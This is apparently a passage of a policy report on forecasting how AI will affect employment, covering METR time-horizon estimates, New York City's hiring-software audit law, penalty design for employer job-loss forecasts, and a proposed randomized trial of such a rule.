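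AI that can handle tasks ten times as long won't necessarily take over ten times as much of a job, and some tenfold increases are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. A translator whose work consists of ten-minute jobs may already have felt most of the change, while an editor who spends a week on each book may not have felt it yet.

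The rate of progress is also uncertain, though less so than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of period affects the doubling time more. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023, which implies 3.6-fold and sevenfold growth in a year, compared with tenfold at the November rate.

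Even a specialist can have trouble forecasting AI progress a few months ahead. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast that the longest task AI could complete would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new set of harder tasks, close to the original forecast. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but Cotra's revision may have been a worse guide to the year than the forecast it replaced. An employer who rewrites an assessment after every new model could overcorrect in the same way.

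### What AI can do and what employers use it for

Faster progress on software tasks doesn't directly change employment. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a paper on how organisations divide work, treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages, and a forecast can go wrong at any of them.

METR's tests work best where a computer can check the answer. When its staff asked models to design new evaluations, they judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much office work is more like designing an evaluation than passing a software test, because its quality is a matter of judgement and errors may take months to appear.

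Benchmarks can also overstate how well AI performs on ordinary work in the same field. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap might come from real tasks that nobody could have completed as set, an objection Naam addresses. Still, the gap is so wide that an employer would be unwise to convert a benchmark score directly into a share of staff time.

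In most occupations, people use AI for less than it could do. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combined estimates of what AI could do with records of how people use Anthropic's models, and found that actual use covers only a fraction of the tasks AI could handle. Lower prices may not close the gap quickly. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) estimated that making a task 10 per cent cheaper for business customers would raise its use by only about 3 per cent. The estimate is preliminary, but it suggests that other obstacles matter more. These could include old computer systems, legal worries, or managers who haven't decided who is responsible for the AI's mistakes.

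An employer's forecast should give the share of work that AI will be doing on a given date. That requires a deployment plan with dates and numbers of users, and an estimate of how fast staff and managers will change their habits. The estimate is harder to produce than the plan, as managers at the US Postal Service found when they lengthened the sorting day.

### The data and who holds it

| What the forecast needs | Who has it | Can anyone know it before deployment? |
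|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on each task | Employer's records, and the staff themselves | Yes, if someone asks the staff |
| Share of those hours that AI will take over, after checking | Employer, from a pilot | For the version tested |
| The occupation's share of costs | Employer's accounts | Yes |
| Price of the AI | Supplier and employer | For the length of the contract |
| Pass-through | Employer, from its pricing plans | Partly, since rivals may force its hand |
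| Volume of work and response to price | Employer's sales records | As an estimate from past changes |
| Turnover by occupation and age | Employer's personnel records | Fairly well, outside a recession |
| Planned hiring and posts to leave unfilled | Employer's budget | Yes, if the employer has decided |
| Work that contractors and freelancers do | Employer's purchasing records | Yes |
| Competitors' plans and staffing | Each competitor | No |
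| What next year's AI will do | AI developers, in part | No |
| Work that doesn't yet exist | Nobody | No |

Employers hold most of this information. Workers usually know the first item better, but they seldom have the accounts, the contract or the hiring budget, so a works council checking a forecast could test the estimate of *a* but little else.

A large company may keep the data for a forecast in separate departments, with pilot results in technology, turnover in personnel and prices in sales. A figure for "jobs affected" that comes only from the technology department will probably be an estimate of a and leave out the rest of the formula.

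A government, unlike a single company, can collect payroll data from every employer in an industry, so it can see job losses at competing firms, but only after they happen. DEWR, Australia's employment department, concludes that the net effect of AI on jobs "cannot be settled by theory or prediction" and that the government has to monitor it with data. That is sensible advice about a national total, but a forecast for one department in one company has a much better chance because half the inputs are already on file.

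### Ranges instead of a single number

Some inputs cannot be known, so a forecast has to show how its results change when those inputs vary. The table gives the number of translators needed if AI takes over 15, 30 or 50 per cent of the work, assuming that the AI is free and that prices fall by the full amount saved.

| Share of work automated | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
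| 15% | 884 | 993 | 1,074 |
| 30% | 759 | 969 | 1,140 |
| 50% | 577 | 889 | 1,185 |

A company that published only the middle figure would report a loss of 31 posts, which sounds reassuring but leaves out outcomes ranging from 423 posts lost to 185 gained. The share of work automated also matters more when elasticity is low. As that share rises from 15 to 50 per cent, the forecast changes by about 100 posts at an elasticity of 2 and by more than 300 at 0.5.

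If attrition leaves 810 translators after two years, the company has to lay people off in only two of the nine cases. In the worse of the two it dismisses 233, or 29 per cent of the remaining staff, which is below the one-third threshold for a federal notice. In the other seven cases it would be hiring again by the end of the second year. A staff representative who saw this table could reasonably spend less time on the number of dismissals and more on which posts the company will refill.

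Evidence can narrow the range. If past price changes suggest an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.8, and a pilot supports a = 0.3, the company will need between 735 and 797 people and lay off between 13 and 75. Staff can then dispute the assumption behind each figure. They might argue, for example, that customers would order far more if the company also offered faster delivery.

National forecasters have begun to make separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of the share of American adults working or looking for work in 2050 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. The forecasts are 59.2, 57.0 and 55.0 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent in 2025, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. In the rapid scenario, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 45.5 to 61.0 per cent, which is nearly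 four times as wide as the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts. Someone who knew exactly how fast AI would improve would therefore still be very unsure how it would affect this share.

An employer can also use a range to avoid commitment. If it forecasts a loss of between zero and 400 posts, it will almost certainly be right, but its staff will learn nothing. The employer should give a range that it thinks has, say, an 80 per cent chance of containing the result, along with the values of a, c, p, e and turnover that produced each end. If the company lost 241 posts after forecasting 31, anyone with those values could check whether the software had done more than expected or customers had bought less.

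## How could a rule be written so that assessments can be checked?

To check a forecast like the translation company's, a regulator needs the original document, the assumptions behind it and later payroll records. A law can provide all three if it requires a response from every employer above a certain size, including those that expect no effect on jobs. New York City instead let employers decide whether its law on hiring software covered them, and few published anything.

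### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that scores, ranks or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software each year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. But these duties apply only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions.

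For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have used such software, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that it didn't apply to them, or may have run an audit without publishing it. Wright and colleagues call the absence of documents "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell how many of these employers broke the law.

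*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search that also found few audits. It had found 116 by early November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies are evading it.

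Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost far more. The published audits compared each group's success rate with that of the most successful group. In Wright and colleagues' sample, 96 per cent of these ratios were above four-fifths, the level below which American regulators suspect discrimination. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. The absence of ticks on New York State's layoff form is ambiguous for the same reason.

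### When the duty should begin

A rule could require an employer to make a forecast when it buys an AI system, starts using it, or expects to lose a certain number of jobs.

An assessment triggered by a purchase, like one tied to any other technology trigger, comes early enough for staff to change the plan but too early for a reliable forecast. Regulators would also receive many forms about tools that affect nobody's job.

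Requiring an assessment when an employer expects job losses would target the cases that matter, but the employer would have to forecast those losses to know whether the rule applied. This problem is part of how Canadian employers avoided their notice rule.

The best compromise is probably to require the assessment when the system goes into regular use, if the law defines that point with numbers. For example, an employer might have to file before AI takes over more than a tenth of the working time in any occupation with at least ten people. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and campaign groups, uses a similar threshold in its Job Impact Assessment Tool, where *Step 2* treats the loss of more than 10 per cent of a job's tasks, weighted by importance, as enough to warrant attention. A small pilot would stay below the filing threshold and provide evidence for the forecast.

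Employers could still understate the share. Every employer above the size threshold should file a short annual statement listing the occupations in which AI does some of the work, or sign a statement that there are none. Failing to file would be a violation in itself. If an employer declared no AI in an occupation and its payroll later showed that the occupation had shrunk by a tenth, the labour department could ask why.

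### What the assessment should contain

A single firm is the simplest unit to assess, but a corporate group can move work between subsidiaries. The parent company should therefore file the assessment, with separate figures for each site and occupation. Only a national statistics office could cover a whole sector, including jobs lost at competitors.

The translation company's forecast for the next two years might look like this, if it thinks each range has an 80 per cent chance of containing the result:

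| Item | Forecast | Record to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Translators' posts removed | 203–265 | Payroll |
| Posts left unfilled when people leave | 190 | Resignations, retirements and new hires |
| Layoffs | 13–75 | Dismissal records |
| Change in hours for remaining staff | None | Payroll |
| Change in freelance work | None | Payments to contractors |
| Share of translators' present work that AI does | 30% | Staff time records |

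The freelance line matters because missing data can change the result. Many of the New York City audits left out candidates whose race or sex the employer didn't know. Gerchick and colleagues showed that counting those candidates could often have put the software below the four-fifths level.

The forecast should also give the expected workload, so that a reviewer doesn't have to decide which job losses AI caused. If an insurer predicts that each person will process 12.5 claims a day instead of 10, a reviewer can check that figure whether claims rise or fall. If the insurer also forecasts the number of claims, the reviewer can tell whether it misjudged that number or the effect of its software.

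### Who checks it, and when

The employer has to write the forecast because it holds most of the data, though staff should be able to challenge its estimate of how they spend their time. It is harder to decide who should check the forecast. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), Local Law 144 relies on auditors whom the employer hires, and the city's rules left the auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their hiring software, so they and their auditors usually cannot see how it works.

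Job forecasts are easier to audit because much of the evidence is in payroll records. A labour department could automatically compare every forecast with those records, then send inspectors to a random sample of companies to examine the assumptions behind their forecasts.

Public inspectors also need a set procedure. The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations in the same documents. The staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook. The city also relied on complaints to find violations, and its hotline misrouted 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls. The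 city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Its oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Publishing each forecast immediately would help job-seekers and local governments, but a company that fears bad publicity will forecast low. New York's reporting bill would make public only industry totals, which outsiders couldn't check. A rule could instead give the forecast to the labour department and worker representatives at once, and to the public after the review, when it would be less sensitive.

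The department should keep every version in one register. New York City has no such register, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved a copy.

The law should fix the review date in advance, because Postal Service managers finished most of their final merger reviews late. Two years seems reasonable, with a headcount after one year. A review after six months would miss most of the jobs lost through attrition, and after five years too much else would have changed. If the company expands what the AI does before the review, it should file a new forecast, and the department should keep the old one.

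### How penalties shape the answers

Suppose an insurer privately expects to cut 80 jobs that cost €60,000 a year each, and that a forecast of 50 or more cuts starts a two-month consultation. The delay would cost the insurer €800,000 in savings. If the fine for a dishonest forecast is €100,000 and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected fine is only €10,000, so the insurer would do better financially to forecast 49 cuts.

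Legislators could raise the fine, but it would have to exceed €8 million to remove the insurer's incentive to forecast fewer job losses. It would be simpler to base the duty to consult on how much work the AI takes over, so that a lower forecast saves the insurer nothing.

If the law punishes only silence, the insurer can write that it expects no significant effect. If the law punishes every error, the insurer will give a uselessly wide range, or even dismiss 80 people when it needs to lose only 60, to match its forecast. The penalties should therefore depend on what the employer did:

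| Employer's conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Files nothing | A daily fine that rises with the size of the payroll |
| Files a forecast that contradicts what it told its board, lenders or shareholders at the time | A much larger fine |
| Files an honest forecast that proves wrong | A written explanation, with no fine |

The most practical way to tell a lie from a mistake is to compare the forecast with the company's board papers, but inspectors would need the power to demand those papers. Companies might also avoid putting their expectations in writing. Wright and colleagues describe a similar risk under Local Law 144, where companies may deliberately avoid measuring bias because they can't be forced to reveal what they have never measured.

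Statisticians have a standard way to discourage very wide ranges. For a range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the result, the score is:

score = width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the result missed it

A lower score is better. The translation company's layoff forecast of 13 to 75 scores 62 if it lays off 51 people, and 212 if it lays off 90. A forecast of 0 to 400 scores 400 in both cases. A company gets the best score on average by giving the range it really believes. The labour department could use poor scores to choose which companies to inspect, but it shouldn't base fines or payments on them, because companies would again have a reason to make the forecast come true.

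### What current proposals ask for

The closest existing model for the process is the voluntary Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research charity, published in 2023 with a grant from the UK's data protection regulator. The employer documents its main choices about the system, identifies the people the system may affect, and works through the risks with them. The employer then writes a plan to reduce the harm and keeps monitoring the results (IFOW, 2023).

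IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* also encourages companies to set up a permanent forum where managers and staff can challenge how a system works. A later version, which Thomas (2024) introduces in *GWAIA*, explains how unions can use the process in collective bargaining. This would give staff an earlier and broader say than a layoff notice. But IFOW's outline of the steps doesn't include a forecast of job numbers, and its guidance doesn't explain how to choose a good technical auditor.

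Partnership on AI's tool covers job losses, but users mark a risk as "present" if its likelihood is above zero. That threshold suits a first look at a new system, but it can't produce a forecast that anyone could later score, because almost every risk has some chance of happening.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but on employment it mainly covers the use of AI to hire and manage workers. It classes AI used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and some allocation of tasks as high-risk. Employers that use such systems will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work. An insurer that uses AI to rank job applicants will have these duties, but the employment category won't apply if it uses AI to process claims and cuts 80 jobs. Public bodies and some private companies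 must also assess certain systems' effects on fundamental rights, but they don't have to forecast job numbers.

In July 2026 the EU also delayed these duties for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to organisations that use the systems as well as to suppliers. Employers must already make sure that their staff understand the AI they use.

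American proposals focus on data and training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief by Mittal and Manning, reviews six bills introduced in Congress in the year to mid-March 2026. Mittal and Manning question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace. A draft federal framework, also from June, would nevertheless require employers to state in a WARN notice when AI was a "substantial factor" in a layoff, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. California's SB 951 uses almost the same test, which leaves employers much the same discretion as Local Law 144 does.

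### Objections from employers

Consultation in France can delay an AI tool by one or two months. A rule that only required companies to file a forecast need not cause any delay, because a company could file and then proceed. But staff would then have less chance to change the plan, so legislators who want to prevent job losses have to accept some delay.

A forecast would reveal trade secrets, including a company's costs, its pricing plans and perhaps its supplier's prices. Keeping the forecast confidential for two years would remove most of the danger, though a company might still not want its staff to see its margins. An inspector could verify the margins and show staff only the result.

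A forecast costs small firms more per worker. If it takes 40 hours of a manager's time at €60 an hour, it costs €2.40 per worker at a company of 1,000 and €120 per worker at a company of 20. Exempting small firms is therefore reasonable, and a sample survey could estimate what happens to jobs at those firms.

Assessment rules may discourage companies from adopting automation. There is some sign of this in New York, where *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported on employers' caution. But German companies with works councils use as much digital technology as others, or only slightly less. Employers have a stronger argument about unequal treatment. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that SB 951 would impose duties on AI layoffs that don't apply to other layoffs of the same size, according to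 the California State Assembly's committee analysis. Requiring the same forecast for every large change in staffing would answer that objection, and companies would no longer gain anything by blaming falling sales instead of AI.

A company could avoid the rule by moving the work to a place without it. California's layoff law requires notice when an employer moves a call centre abroad, whatever share of its staff this affects. A forecast could similarly track jobs at their original location, so that moving them would count as a loss there. No rule of this kind would apply to a foreign competitor that takes the company's customers.

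### Support that needs no forecast

A government can also help laid-off workers without knowing in advance which companies will cut jobs. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net for workers* (2026). Because the extension would depend on the jobless rate, nobody would have to decide whether AI had caused a particular layoff.

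A New Jersey proposal would give 26 extra weeks of support to workers displaced by AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. If eligibility depended on the employer's own account, two people dismissed for similar reasons could receive very different support.

Mittal and Manning also favour stronger unemployment insurance and policies that expand as AI's effects grow. The case is strong because benefits help every displaced worker, including those at small firms and at competitors of the company that automated. A benefit tied to the jobless rate would also cost little if the forecasts were wrong and unemployment stayed low.

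Tying extra unemployment benefits to the overall jobless rate has two weaknesses. An occupation can collapse without much change in that rate, so its former workers would get no extra help. American unemployment insurance also generally requires recent work, which excludes many of the young people who were never hired, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. Retraining could reach them, but governments need some forecast to know what to train people for. A forecast for an occupation or a region would be enough.

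### A trial of the rule

No evidence reviewed so far shows whether a checkable forecast would save jobs, so a government could introduce the duty in stages and measure its effect. The duty might apply to companies with at least 1,000 staff from 2028, 500 from 2029 and 250 from 2030. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below each threshold, before and after the duty began. To stop companies from shrinking to avoid the rule, the law should determine who is covered by using headcount from a year before the bill appeared.

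A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. Companies would declare that they were about to put an AI system into regular use, and the labour department would then assign them at random to one of three groups for two years:

| Group | Duty | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A | No forecast | What happens without the rule |
| B | A sealed forecast, which only the statistics office sees | Whether making a forecast changes decisions (B against A) |
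| C | A forecast that staff see, followed by consultation | Whether consultation saves jobs, and whether bargaining distorts the forecast (C against B) |

The sealed forecasts are the most useful part. Companies in group C would probably be inflating their opening figures if they predicted far more job losses than those in group B, and hiding losses from their staff if they predicted far fewer.

The trial would have to concentrate on workplaces where AI is doing a lot of the work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, it needs roughly this many companies in each group:

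n = 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of job growth, which measures how much growth varies between companies, and d is the difference the rule makes. Suppose s is 20 percentage points. Finance chiefs expected AI to remove about 0.4 per cent of jobs in 2026, so a rule that prevented a quarter of those losses would make a difference of 0.1 points. Detecting that would take 640,000 companies per group. But if the trial looked only at occupations that AI was expected to shrink by 20 per cent, preventing a quarter of the loss would make a difference of 5 points, which would take only 256 companies per group to detect.

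Companies might hide their AI projects to stay out of the lottery, and a separate survey of AI use would help show how many did. Most of the data on results would come from payroll records. In May 2026 California's governor ordered the state's employment department to build a dashboard of AI's effects on employment from unemployment insurance data within 90 days, according to the Assembly's analysis. Such data can show how many people each employer pays, but they usually omit occupations and freelancers, so companies in the trial would have to report both.

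The forecasts would pass if they were more accurate than simply assuming last year's trend would continue, and if about 80 per cent of the results fell within the stated ranges. To see whether displacement was prevented or only its effects softened, researchers could compare groups A and C after two years on total posts, including those filled by new recruits, and on how soon the people who left found work and at what pay. Jobs at competitors would need a separate comparison, perhaps by assigning whole industries in some regions to the same group.
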